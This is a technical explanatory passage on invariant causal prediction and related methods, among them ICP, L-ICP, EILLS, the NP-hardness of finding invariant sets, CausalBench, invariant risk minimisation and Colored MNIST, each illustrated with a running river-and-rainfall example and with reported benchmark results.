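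### When the target's own mechanism changes

Hidden causes can make the target's mechanism seem to have changed when it hasn't. Sometimes the mechanism does change, for example because engineers dredged the riverbed. Under faithfulness, a direct intervention on Y makes every candidate set of causes fail the invariance test, so ICP identifies no causes.

If interventions on the target are rare, Peters and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit V on the number of environments they affect. A set of variables then passes if it is invariant across the remaining environments for some choice of up to V environments to leave out. The true parents still pass, because one of those choices leaves out all the affected environments.

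This also makes it easier for other sets to pass. The previous section used three environments: a baseline, one with more variable rainfall and one with a cruder gauge. ICP needed all three to accept only {X1}. If we allow for one intervention on the river, the empty set passes once we leave out the environment with variable rainfall, and ICP returns nothing. The approach therefore needs many more environments than suspected interventions.

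**Changing noise.** ICP rejects {X1} if the variance of the river's noise changes, even if the effect of rain stays the same. A test that compared only the coefficients would accept {X1}, but it would also accept the empty set, which has no coefficients to compare, unless the river's average height changed.

Causal Dantzig still works here if X1 is the only predictor, because the river's noise is unrelated to rainfall. It fails if we include the gauge reading, which contains that noise. We can include the gauge reading only if the extra noise is just measurement error in Y and never reaches the gauge.

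*Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (Mey and Castro, 2024) allows the causes to have different effects in each environment, but requires the target's noise to have the same distribution in all of them. For each candidate set of causes, its method, L-ICP, fits a separate regression in each environment. It rejects the set if the ratio of the smallest to the largest residual sum of squares is too low to be due to chance.

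Suppose dredging halves the effect of rain, so that Y ← 0.5·X1 + NY, and changes nothing else. The residual variances in the running example are:

| Subset | Before dredging | After dredging | L-ICP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 1.25 | Fails |
| {X1} | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| {X2} | 0.67 | 0.56 | Fails |
| {X1, X2} | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |

L-ICP returns X1, while ICP rejects all four sets because the coefficients or the residual variance changes in each. The change in the river's mechanism makes ICP uninformative but lets L-ICP identify the cause, even though the distribution of rainfall stays the same. Mey and Castro prove that with unlimited data, any set that leaves out a parent fails for almost all values of the coefficients and noise variances.

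They compared the methods on simulated data with six candidates, two of them parents, aiming for false causes in at most 10% of runs:

| What varies between environments | Runs with a false cause (ICP / L-ICP) | Runs that missed a parent (ICP / L-ICP) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors, in all environments | 0.3% / 7.7% | 33.7% / 24.3% |
| Predictors, in 1 of 100 environments | 0.7% / 10.7% | 50.3% / 70.3% |
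| Coefficients of the target | 0.7% / 7.0% | 96.7% / 3.3% |

L-ICP is clearly better when the coefficients change. When they don't, ICP can pool the data to estimate them, which probably helps explain why it missed fewer parents in the second row. L-ICP's test assumes Gaussian noise, and heavier-tailed noise sometimes raised its rate of false causes above 10%. Like ICP, L-ICP assumes that no hidden confounder links the target's noise to the target's parents.

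### What the data can and cannot check

An empty output from ICP can mean two things, depending on which sets passed. If the empty set passed, the environments may not differ in a useful way. If no set passed, at least one assumption is probably false, though the data may not show which. For example, a warm spring that adds 2 units of unmeasured snowmelt and a reservoir release that adds 2 units directly to the river produce the same data on rainfall, height and gauge readings.

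For Causal Dantzig, wide confidence intervals are a sign that the environments did not shift every predictor enough. With three or more environments, an analyst can also check whether different pairs give the same coefficients. In the storm example, comparing the randomised experiment with the first year gave 2/3, but comparing it with the second year gives (5 − 5) / (5 − 4) = 0. Such a disagreement shows that the environments differ by more than additive shifts.

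The assumption that the environment affects the target only through the predictors is harder to check. Suppose storms still raise the river directly but rain has no effect, and the year with cloud seeding also had a warm spring. Average rainfall and the average height of the river both rise by 2. If rainfall is the only candidate, ordinary ICP returns nothing. It rejects the empty set because the average height changes, and it rejects {X1} because the best prediction of Y is 0.5·X1 in the first year and 0.5·X1 + 1 in the second. The weaker test for hidden confounders also rejects the empty set, but it accepts {X1} because Y − X1 has the same distribution in both years, so it wrongly returns rain as a cause. Allowing for hidden confounders thus removes some of ICP's protection against this mistake. With only these two years of data, someone would have to know from another source that the spring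 was warm to catch it.

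## Can the causes be found when there are many candidate variables?

With p candidate variables, invariant causal prediction (ICP) has 2^p sets to test, since each variable is either in or out. At a thousand tests per second, this would take 17 minutes for 20 candidates and about 35 years for 40. Data on gene activity can have thousands of candidates.

The usual remedy, as in the yeast experiment, is to preselect a few variables that predict the target well and test only their subsets. Ten preselected variables have 1,024 subsets, however many candidates there were at the start. But ICP's limit on false causes then holds only if the preselection keeps every parent. A dropped parent becomes a hidden cause, so ICP may return nothing, or it may return an indirect cause, such as cloud cover instead of rain.

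Preselection can easily drop a parent, because it ranks variables by how much they help prediction. Suppose 20 gauges measure the river in the running example, each with a noise variance of 1/2. The best prediction of the river's height (Y) then gives every gauge a coefficient twice as large as that of the rainfall (X1). If we keep the ten variables with the largest coefficients, we keep ten gauges and drop the rainfall, which is the only cause.

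Preselection also fails if there are too many parents. In the smaller simulated problems in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, 40% of the candidates were parents. ICP could handle only ten preselected variables, so with 30 candidates and 12 parents it could not find all the parents.

### One objective instead of many tests

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, replace the separate tests with a single quantity to minimise. Their estimator, EILLS, chooses the coefficients β that minimise

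```
average over environments of E[(Y − β·X)²]
  + γ · sum over variables j with βj ≠ 0 of
        the average over environments of (E[Xj·(Y − β·X)])²
```

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is a penalty with strength γ. The penalty is zero only if, in every environment, the residual is uncorrelated with every variable in use. That happens only if β is the best linear predictor from those variables in each environment separately.

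In environments A (the baseline) and C (a cruder gauge) from earlier, EILLS with γ = 0 is the same as pooled regression and predicts 0.71·X1 + 0.29·X2, where X2 is the gauge reading. The best coefficients for {X2} and {X1, X2} differ between A and C, so a large γ rules both sets out. The empty set and {X1} have no penalty, and {X1} has the smaller error, 1 instead of 2. Once γ exceeds about 2, EILLS therefore returns X1, although ICP returns nothing from the same data.

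With environments A and B (more variable rainfall), EILLS makes a mistake that ICP avoids. The coefficients of {X1, X2} are the same in both environments, so EILLS does not penalise this set. The set's error of 1/2 is lower than that of X1 alone, so EILLS uses the gauge however large γ is.

Fan and colleagues' identification condition excludes this case. A variable is linearly spurious if, on average over the environments, it correlates with the noise in Y. The condition requires every set that contains such a variable to have different best coefficients in at least two environments. It doesn't require the causes to change, which is why A and C are enough. If the condition fails, EILLS can return false causes, whereas ICP tends to return too few variables.

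The size of the change matters too. In the example of cows and camels, if the background matches the animal in 90% of pictures in one data set and 60% in another, a moderate γ is enough. With 90% and 89%, γ and the amount of data must both be much larger.

If the condition holds and γ is large enough, Fan and colleagues prove that two environments can suffice. In well-behaved cases with n observations from each of E environments, the error in the coefficients is at most of the order of

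√(p/(n·E)) + p/n

The first term is the best possible rate for ordinary linear regression on p variables, and it dominates unless there are very many environments. So finding the causal coefficients takes roughly as much data as finding the best predictor. However, the theorem applies to the objective's global minimum, and the exact method for finding it still searches every subset.

### Why no fast method is likely to work in every case

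Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that the difficulty lies in the problem itself and not just in existing algorithms. Even with only two environments, and with all variances and covariances known exactly, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both. This means that a fast algorithm for this problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proposed solution. "Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

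The proof translates a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a question about invariant sets. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies them all. Each clause with three different variables allows seven of the eight settings of those variables. For a formula with k clauses, Gu and colleagues create one candidate predictor for each allowed setting of each clause, plus one extra, for a total of 7k + 1.

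In the first environment the predictors are uncorrelated, and each has a coefficient of 1 whichever others we include. In the second, the covariances are such that all the coefficients in a set equal 1 only if three things hold:

- The set contains the extra predictor.
- It contains exactly k of the others.
- No two of those k conflict, either by belonging to the same clause or by giving some variable opposite values.

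For each ordinary predictor in the set, the regression equations require certain terms to add up to exactly 1/2. The extra predictor adds 1/2 and every conflict adds 1, so the extra predictor must be present and there can be no conflicts. The extra predictor's equation fixes the number of other predictors at k. An invariant set therefore contains one allowed setting for each clause, with no contradictions between them, and so gives a solution of the formula. Each solution also corresponds to exactly one invariant set.

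Unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time (P = NP), which is an open question, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether an invariant set exists.

More data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of the covariances. Gu and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard if the residual variance must also be the same in both environments, or if each predictor correlates with only a few others. It is also hard when at most one invariant set exists, although that proof uses a randomised reduction. Finding an approximate solution is hard too. If P ≠ NP, any fast algorithm must sometimes return an answer that is far from every invariant solution. This differs from sparse regression, where the lasso can predict reasonably well even when it picks the wrong variables.

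But these are worst-case results. The covariances in the proof encode a logic puzzle, and there is no particular reason to expect data from rivers or hospitals to encode one. A method can still be fast and correct on most real problems, but its users need either an extra assumption or some way to check the answer.

### A penalty based on small sets

Gu and colleagues propose a method that takes the first route. It adds a weighted penalty to pooled regression:

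pooled squared error + γ · sum over j of w(j)·|βj|

The method computes the weight w(j) from every set of at most k variables that includes variable j. For each set, it measures how much the best prediction varies between environments, and w(j) is the smallest of these values. If any of these sets is invariant, w(j) is zero. Once the weights are known, the remaining problem is convex, so a standard lasso algorithm can solve it.

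With environments A and C and k = 1, rainfall has zero weight and the gauge has a positive weight. As γ rises from 0 to about 1.4 (with standardised variables), the gauge's coefficient falls steadily from 0.29 to 0 and rainfall's rises from 0.71 to 1. The method thus moves smoothly from pooled regression to the causal predictor. The predictors in between can be useful if the shift is mild.

The extra assumption is that every parent belongs to some invariant set of at most k variables. This can fail if k is too small, as in the example of the dam operators who offset half of the rain. When someone fixed the release, neither rainfall nor release was invariant alone, but the pair was. The method would therefore penalise both causes with k = 1, and k = 2 would be enough to avoid this. With 100 candidates, the number of sets to examine rises from 5,050 for k = 2 to 166,750 for k = 3.

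Gu and colleagues used k = 2 on two real prediction problems. In the first, they predicted the daily returns of two property stocks from 199 variables, training on two periods of 100 days and testing on four later ones. In the worst test period, the method explained on average 13% of the variance for one stock and 5% for the other. The lasso and Causal Dantzig both did worse than always predicting zero. In the second, they predicted four climate variables for 2020 from 420 candidates, training on data from 1950 and 2000. The method's error was lower than the lasso's on all four, but only by 3% to 4%.

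These tests show that the method can run on hundreds of candidates and predict well, but not that it found the causes, because the true parents are unknown and the researchers chose γ by how accurately the method predicted in a separate validation environment.

### Searching without trying every set

Another approach, the Gumbel trick, replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to include each variable with a probability that gradient descent can adjust. Fan and colleagues used it to run EILLS on simulated problems with 70 candidates. FAIR, an adversarial method from an overlapping group of researchers, uses the trick with neural networks. One network predicts the target from the chosen variables, while another searches for any function of those variables that correlates with the residual in some environment. FAIR can therefore detect nonlinear failures of invariance that EILLS would miss.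 But the search can get stuck, and Gu and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

NegDRO solves a minimax problem to find coefficients that give the same average error in every environment, so it doesn't have to choose between sets of variables. This also works with some hidden confounders, but only if the whole system is linear and the environments differ by additive interventions, much as in Causal Dantzig. Bayesian invariant prediction, one of the methods tried on the yeast data, still either includes or excludes each variable, and it estimates a probability for each set. Its exact version has to evaluate every set, and the faster approximation is not guaranteed to find the most probable one.

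The October 2026 paper on *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming* checks the answer by scoring a set on how much the regression coefficients and the residual variance differ between environments. Both parts are useful. Suppose the gauge has a noise variance of 2 in one year. The next year, it registers only half the river's height, with a noise variance of 1.5. The best prediction from the gauge alone is 0.5·X2 in both years, but its residual variance rises from 1 to 1.5.

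Comparing the coefficients directly can also reveal differences that ICP's pooled test misses. Let W be a weather station's noisy measurement of the rainfall. In one year the rainfall has variance 1 and the measurement error has variance 4, and in the next year the two variances swap. The best coefficient for predicting the river from W changes from 0.2 to 0.8. But the pooled regression has a coefficient of 0.5, and its residual variance is 2.25 in both years, so ICP's faster test accepts {W} however much data there is.

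The method searches for the best set by assigning each variable a 0 or a 1, then temporarily allowing any value in between. This makes the problem convex, and its solution gives a lower bound on the score that any real set can achieve. If the bound for one branch of the search is worse than the score of the best set found so far, the solver discards the whole branch. This standard technique, called branch and bound, can still take exponential time, but at any moment the bounds limit how far the current answer's score could be from the best one. Coordinate descent is a quicker alternative that adds or drops one variable at a time until no change helps, but it gives no such limit.

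The same method can replace ICP's intersection of accepted sets. For each variable, the solver finds the most invariant set that leaves it out. If even that set is clearly not invariant, the variable must belong to every invariant set and is therefore a parent. This takes p searches instead of 2^p tests. With enough data, and if the procedure for setting its thresholds covers the right sets, the method also limits the risk of returning a false cause.

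*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming* gives these sizes and times:

| Method | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ICP, every subset | 10 after preselection | Over 10 seconds |
| EILLS, every subset | 15 after preselection | Over 10 seconds |
| Mixed-integer solver | Up to 50 | Limit of 180 seconds |
| Coordinate descent | Up to 100 | Fastest method tested below 50 candidates |
| FAIR | 11 | Over 1,000 seconds |

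Coordinate descent and the full solver gave nearly identical estimates for up to 50 candidates, so coordinate descent seems to lose little accuracy. But the results for 100 candidates come only from coordinate descent, without proof that the answer is the best one.

The FAIR result comes from a test on a real device, a computer-controlled light tunnel with 11 candidate variables and five known causes of an infrared reading. As the number of environments grew, coordinate descent recovered the causes more accurately than any other method tested. FAIR found none of them, possibly because 10,000 training steps were too few. The test is useful because the causes are known, but 11 variables have only 2,048 subsets, so it is weak evidence about larger problems.

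### Thousands of cells, hundreds of genes

The largest public test of causal discovery on real interventions is *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022). It uses two data sets in which biologists reduced the activity of one gene at a time and measured the response in individual cells. Each has about 163,000 cells, including roughly 11,000 without any intervention. One data set covers interventions on 622 genes and the other on 383. The task is to find the whole network of effects between genes, which is harder than finding the parents of one target. The benchmark did not include ICP or the other invariance methods above.

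Nobody knows the true network, so the benchmark scores each predicted network in two main ways, using cells held out from training. If the network has an arrow from gene A to gene B, intervening on A should change the distribution of B, and larger changes give a higher score. The benchmark also counts how often intervening on A changes the distribution of B when the network has no path from A to B, since each such change suggests a missed effect. A third check compares the arrows with databases of known interactions.

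Methods that used the interventions did not do better overall than methods that used only data from unperturbed cells. The clearest comparison is between GES, which searches for the best-scoring graph in observational data, and GIES, Hauser and Bühlmann's extension of it to interventions. GIES did no better on either data set. The two methods that performed best overall, neither of which uses interventions, were GRNBoost, which uses decision trees to predict each gene from the others, and the simple baseline that sorts variables by their variance. DCDI-G, a neural network method that uses interventions, came second on one data set and third on the other.

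This seems to contradict the theory, in which interventions settle questions that observations cannot. Scale is probably part of the explanation, because most of the methods, including GIES and DCDI-G, could not process all the genes at once within the 30-hour limit. Chevalley and colleagues therefore split the genes into groups and ran the methods on each group. Every gene outside a group then becomes a possible hidden confounder, and the methods cannot find causal links between groups. Genes also regulate each other in feedback loops, which most of these methods assume do not exist.

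The scoring is also limited because it cannot separate direct effects from indirect ones, so a method gets no credit for correctly leaving out an indirect arrow. Still, the interventions clearly contain usable information, since the benchmark relies on them to judge the answers, so the result is evidence against the algorithms available in 2022 rather than against experiments.

More data did not reliably help either. DCDI's scores improved with more cells and, on one data set, with more interventions. GIES's scores got worse with more cells and, on the other data set, with more interventions.

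The organisers then ran an open contest on this kind of data, which Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023) describe in *The CausalBench challenge*. *CausalBench* credits the contest with major progress on both weaknesses, poor scaling and poor use of interventions.

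## Can neural networks learn stable relations from images, text and other raw inputs?

The methods described so far start from a list of candidate causes, such as rainfall and a gauge reading. A photograph is a grid of thousands of pixels, and asking which pixel causes the label "cow" makes little sense. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relations hold between the things photographed, so a method first has to recover something like those things from the pixels.

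A small version of the problem uses the running example. Suppose our instruments record only two mixtures of the rainfall (X1) and the gauge reading (X2):

```
U1 = X1 + X2
U2 = X1 − X2
```

The three environments from earlier are A (the baseline), B (more variable rainfall) and C (a cruder gauge). The best coefficient for predicting the river's height (Y) from U1 is 0.5 in A and 0.33 in C. For U2 it is −0.5 in A and −0.2 in C, so neither is stable alone. The pair {U1, U2} also fails, because it carries the same information as {X1, X2}, and the empty set fails between A and B. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) therefore returns nothing. Yet the average of U1 and U2 is X1, which has the same relation to the river in all three environments. With raw inputs, we have to search over functions of the input, called representations, not just subsets of it.

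### Does the input cause the label?

A prediction task is causal if the input causes the label, and anticausal if the label causes the input. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each. Whether readers vote a product review "helpful" depends on its text, so predicting the votes from the text is a causal task. Predicting a film review's star rating from its text is anticausal, because the reviewer writes the text to explain the rating.

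In a purely anticausal task, a predictor limited to the target's causes would have nothing to use, but the way the label produces part of the input can still be stable. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) discusses a network that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance differed between clinics, partly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. But the disease presumably damages blood vessels in the same way everywhere.

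Suppose that at every clinic, damaged vessels show up in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. If half of a clinic's patients have the disease, a patient with damaged vessels has it with probability 0.89. If a tenth do, the probability is 0.47. The distribution of the label given the feature therefore changes between clinics, even though the distribution of the feature given the label stays the same.

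Wang and Veitch consider shifts that leave all causal relationships intact but change an unobserved common cause of the label and some nuisance, such as lighting. They prove that three families of causal structure are compatible with such shifts, and that a representation unaffected by the nuisance satisfies a different condition in each:

| Structure | Example | What is the same in every environment |
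|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Disease predicted from a retinal photograph | The representation's distribution given the label |
| Confounded descendant | Disease predicted from medical tests that reflect both its causes and its effects | The label's distribution given the representation |
| Confounded outcome | Helpful votes predicted from a review, when cheerful customers both write and vote more positively | The representation's overall distribution |

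ICP looks for the condition in the second row. Enforcing the wrong condition can be harmful. Damaged vessels appear in 45% of all patients at the first invented clinic and 17% at the second, so a method that required features to have the same overall distribution at both would discard the most useful feature in the photograph.

It isn't always obvious whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss both possibilities for handwritten digits. Someone decides to write a 7 and then writes it, which makes recognition anticausal. But if the label is what human annotators say when they see the image, the image causes the label. As long as annotators everywhere label in the same way, the label's distribution given the image is then stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of working. This argument doesn't apply when the label for an X-ray comes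 from a biopsy, because the label isn't produced by looking at the image.

**Counterfactual invariance** states the goal for a single example. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film, and let X(z) be the review we would have seen if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Swapping a comedy actor's name for a romantic lead's in a film review should not change the star rating a model predicts. Nobody observes both versions of a real review, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that can be tested on ordinary data. They consider a model whose predictions stay the same when Z, an attribute that should be irrelevant, is changed. In an anticausal task, where the label causes the input, the predictions of such a model are independent of Z among examples with the same label. In a causal task,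 where the input causes the label, they are independent of Z overall if a hidden confounder links Z to the label. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a model can meet them and still change its predictions when Z changes.

Veitch and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon clothing reviews, adding a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one anticausal test, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about a random variable Z that was correlated with the review score. They then reversed the alteration and counted how often the predicted score changed. The penalty that matched the causal structure reduced this to 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% at best for the mismatched penalty. In another anticausal test, which swapped positive and negative adjectives, the mismatched penalty made the predictions more sensitive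 to the swap.

The matching penalty also helped under distribution shift. In a causal task, the label agreed with the review's sentiment in 30% of the training examples. On test data where the two agreed 80% of the time, BERT without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did much better, but lost some accuracy on data like the training set. The approach needs only one environment, but researchers must identify the nuisance variable and record it, or at least a proxy for it.

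### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, does not require anyone to name the nuisance. It needs only a label showing which environment each example came from. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, usually a neural network, and a classifier w that turns the representation into a prediction. With R_e for the average error in environment e, the objective is:

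```
minimise over Φ and w:   sum over e of R_e(w∘Φ)
subject to:              in every environment e, no other classifier
                         on top of Φ has a lower error than w
```

The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for any given Φ means solving another optimisation problem in each environment.

A shared classifier indicates invariance. With squared error, for example, the best possible classifier returns the expected value of the label given the representation. If one classifier is the best in every environment, this expected value must be the same in all of them, at least for values of the representation that occur in each. The gauge reading fails this test because its best coefficient is higher in B than in A. Unlike ICP, IRM compares only the expected value, so it tolerates changes in the variance of the target's noise.

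The two-level problem is too expensive for a large network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They fix the classifier as multiplication by w = 1, so that Φ is the whole predictor, and measure whether changing w slightly would reduce the error:

```
sum over e of  [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]
```

The compromise predictor 0.75·X2 has a slope of 0.375 in A, where a smaller multiple of X2 would be better, and −0.75 in B, where a larger multiple would be better, so its penalty is positive. For X1, the slope is zero in both A and B.

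The choice of environments matters as much for IRM as for earlier methods. With environments A and B, IRM keeps the gauge for the same reason EILLS does. With A and C, the only linear predictors that incur no penalty are X1 and the constant 0, so a large λ leads to X1, even if the network receives only the mixtures U1 and U2.

In anticausal tasks, there may be no shared classifier. At the two invented eye clinics, the best estimate for a patient with damaged vessels was 0.89 at one and 0.47 at the other. Wang and Veitch show that IRM can still work if we first reweight the examples so that every environment has the same proportion of each label. At the clinics, this makes both estimates 0.89. They say that IRM users already do this routinely, often without documenting it, and that it is critical even for a toy demonstration in the original IRM paper.

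### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but Arjovsky and colleagues flip it at random for 25% of images, so no predictor based on the digit's shape can exceed 75% accuracy. They then colour each image red or green so that the colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

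The design resembles the running example. The digit is a cause of the final label and the colour is an effect of the label, but during training the colour predicts the label better than the digit does.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

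ERM relies on colour and does far worse than guessing when the correlation between colour and label reverses. IRM is nearly as accurate as the network trained on images without colour.

However, the comparison unfairly favoured IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, and ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks with random settings and a squared-error loss, IRM still clearly beat ERM in the test environment. But when they chose among the IRM networks using only the training environments, as one would have to in practice, the chosen network did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting 0, which is halfway between the two labels.

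### Unstable features that cancel out

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many environments IRM needs. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and some hidden features have the same relation to it in every environment. The relation between the label and the other d features, called environmental features, varies. All features are Gaussian given the label, and the network's input is some function of them. If that function and the representation are both linear, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more than d environments, barring coincidences. With d or fewer, it generally selects a predictor that uses environmental features.

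The proof rests on the fact that unstable features can cancel. Suppose the background of a photograph has two environmental features, greenness and brightness, each with noise of variance 1:

| Environment | Average greenness | Average brightness | Average of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 × label | 1 × label | 3 × label |
| Second | 1 × label | 2 × label | 3 × label |
| Third | 2 × label | 2 × label | 4 × label |

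With only the first two environments, each of the two features is unstable on its own, but their sum is stable. The sum has the same mean and variance given the label in both environments, so the same classifier is optimal in both. Adding the sum to the stable features lowers the error, so IRM uses it. The resulting predictor fails wherever the background's relation to the label reverses. With the third environment included, no weighted sum of the two features works equally well in all three.

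In general, each environment adds one equation for the weights to satisfy, and d weights can usually satisfy d equations. Photographs may have thousands of environmental features, but few data sets have that many environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor built only from environmental features can even beat the best stable predictor in the training environments.

IRM can also fail when the representation can be nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that keeps only the stable features for inputs that resemble the training data and keeps every feature for all other inputs. A predictor using this representation matches the best stable predictor on nearly all the training data, so its penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like ERM, and if the correlations reverse strongly enough, it can be wrong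 on about 97% of examples. A near-perfect score on IRM's practical objective therefore does not guarantee stability, although the result does not show that ordinary training would find such a contrived solution. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap.

**Risk extrapolation**, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises the variance of the error between environments instead of IRM's slope. In the running example, X1 has an error of 1 in A, B and C, while (X1 + X2)/2 has errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.25, so the causal predictor gets the lower penalty. Unlike IRM, risk extrapolation also penalises X1 if the river's own noise changes between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to this objective. In the background example, the sum of greenness and brightness has the same error in the first two environments,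 so it incurs no penalty there.

### A counterexample with two bits

More environments do not always help IRM's practical version. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to a label and two inputs, all equal to +1 or −1. The shape input disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour input disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives each method's loss, which is half the squared error:

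| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, two-level objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical version (large λ) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two-level objective gives a predictor that ignores colour, but the practical version relies on colour even more than ERM does. In the first environment, when shape and colour are both +1, it predicts 0.956, while the true average label is 0.946. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, it predicts 0.294, while the true average is 0.385. Its predictions are therefore too confident when the inputs agree and not confident enough when they disagree. The penalty doesn't detect these errors because it only measures whether scaling all predictions up or down together would reduce the loss, and the two errors cancel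 in that measure.

They also cancel in every other environment of this type. The slope is a linear function of how often colour disagrees with the label, so if it is zero at 20% and at 25%, it is zero everywhere. Adding any number of training environments with a disagreement rate below 28% does not change the result.

Finite samples cause the opposite problem, because chance makes the measured disagreement rates slightly wrong. With three or more environments, there may then be no useful predictor that satisfies the constraint exactly. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which errors of at most half a percentage point make the strict version always predict 0. A moderate λ avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

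Even the two-level objective can pick the wrong predictor when several are invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the other's loss varies between about 0.455 and 0.5. If the second has the lower loss in all the training environments, IRM chooses it, although its worst-case loss is higher. A predictor's error can change even when the relation between its feature and the label is stable, because the feature may vary less in a new environment and so explain less of the variation in the label.

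### Pretrained networks

These results concern networks trained from scratch or idealised models, whereas most image classifiers now start from a pretrained network. In October 2026, Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, compared several objectives on top of a ResNet18, an image network that others had already trained on the large ImageNet collection. They kept that network fixed and trained only a small network on its outputs. Each benchmark has four domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each test leaves one out of training. These are the average accuracies on the domain left out:

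| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | Risk extrapolation | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 73.6% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 59.6% |

IRM and risk extrapolation made almost no difference. Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, measures how badly a representation violates each of the three conditions in Wang and Veitch's scheme, and puts most weight on the one it can come closest to satisfying. Its gains of 2 to 4 points are consistent with the idea that the condition should match the causal structure. But Behnam and Wang chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on the test domain, and ERM has no penalty to tune, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. On PACS, their tests also rejected all three conditions in every split.

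Fine-tuning the whole network instead, with photographs as the test domain, gave scores of 95.1% for ERM, 95.2% for IRM and 95.0% for SaCRL. Photographs resemble the images in ImageNet, so the pretrained network probably left little room for improvement. This test used a single split with three runs per method, so it is weak evidence about harder shifts.

On a version of Colored MNIST with 5,000 training images per environment, IRM classified 21.3% of test images correctly, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 45.2% for SaCRL. The results varied a lot between runs, and all three averages are below the 50% that guessing would give. IRM's success in 2019 evidently depended on details of the training.

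### Learning from actual interventions

IRM treats environments as different without using any knowledge of how they differ. If someone has intervened on a known variable, we know at least part of how they differ.

Interventions can help recover the hidden variables. Suppose we again see only the mixtures U1 and U2, and someone jams the gauge at 3. The difference U1 − U2 equals 2·X2, so it stays at 6 while U1 and U2 each still vary with the rain. If someone then holds the rainfall fixed instead of the gauge, the sum U1 + U2 stays constant. We can recover both variables, up to their scale, by finding the combination that stops varying in each experiment. This simple version needs linear mixtures, precise instruments and a do-intervention on each variable. Recovering variables from images takes further assumptions, because a camera mixes its inputs in a far more complicated way.

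*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) presents RepLIn, a method with a more modest goal than discovering the causal model. It assumes that we already know which variable someone intervened on and what its parents are, and that the training data include labels for all of them.

Suppose A (the river in the running example) causes B (the gauge), both affect the input, and we want to predict A even when its usual link to B is broken. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove for a linear model that adding experimental data in which B is random does not stop ERM from relying on B as long as some of the training data are observational. For instance, let A have variance 1, let B equal A in the observational data, and let the input contain a signal of each with independent noise of variance 1. Without experimental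 data, the best predictor of A gives both signals a weight of 0.33. If half the data come from an experiment that draws B at random with variance 1, the weight on B's signal falls only to 0.13.

RepLIn instead uses the fact that randomising B makes it independent of A. It learns a separate representation for each variable and adds two terms to the usual prediction loss:

- On interventional examples only, a penalty on any statistical dependence between the two representations.
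- On all examples, a reward for dependence between each representation and its own label, so that the network can't satisfy the first term by learning something irrelevant.

The main test uses synthetic points arranged like the blades of a windmill. The variable A determines which blade a point is on, and B determines its distance from the centre. The blades are bent, so A is harder to infer from a point's position than B. In the observational data A and B are always equal, so a network can predict A from the distance. With 39,600 observational and 400 interventional examples, ERM predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on observational data but 58.6% on interventional data, where guessing would be right about half the time.

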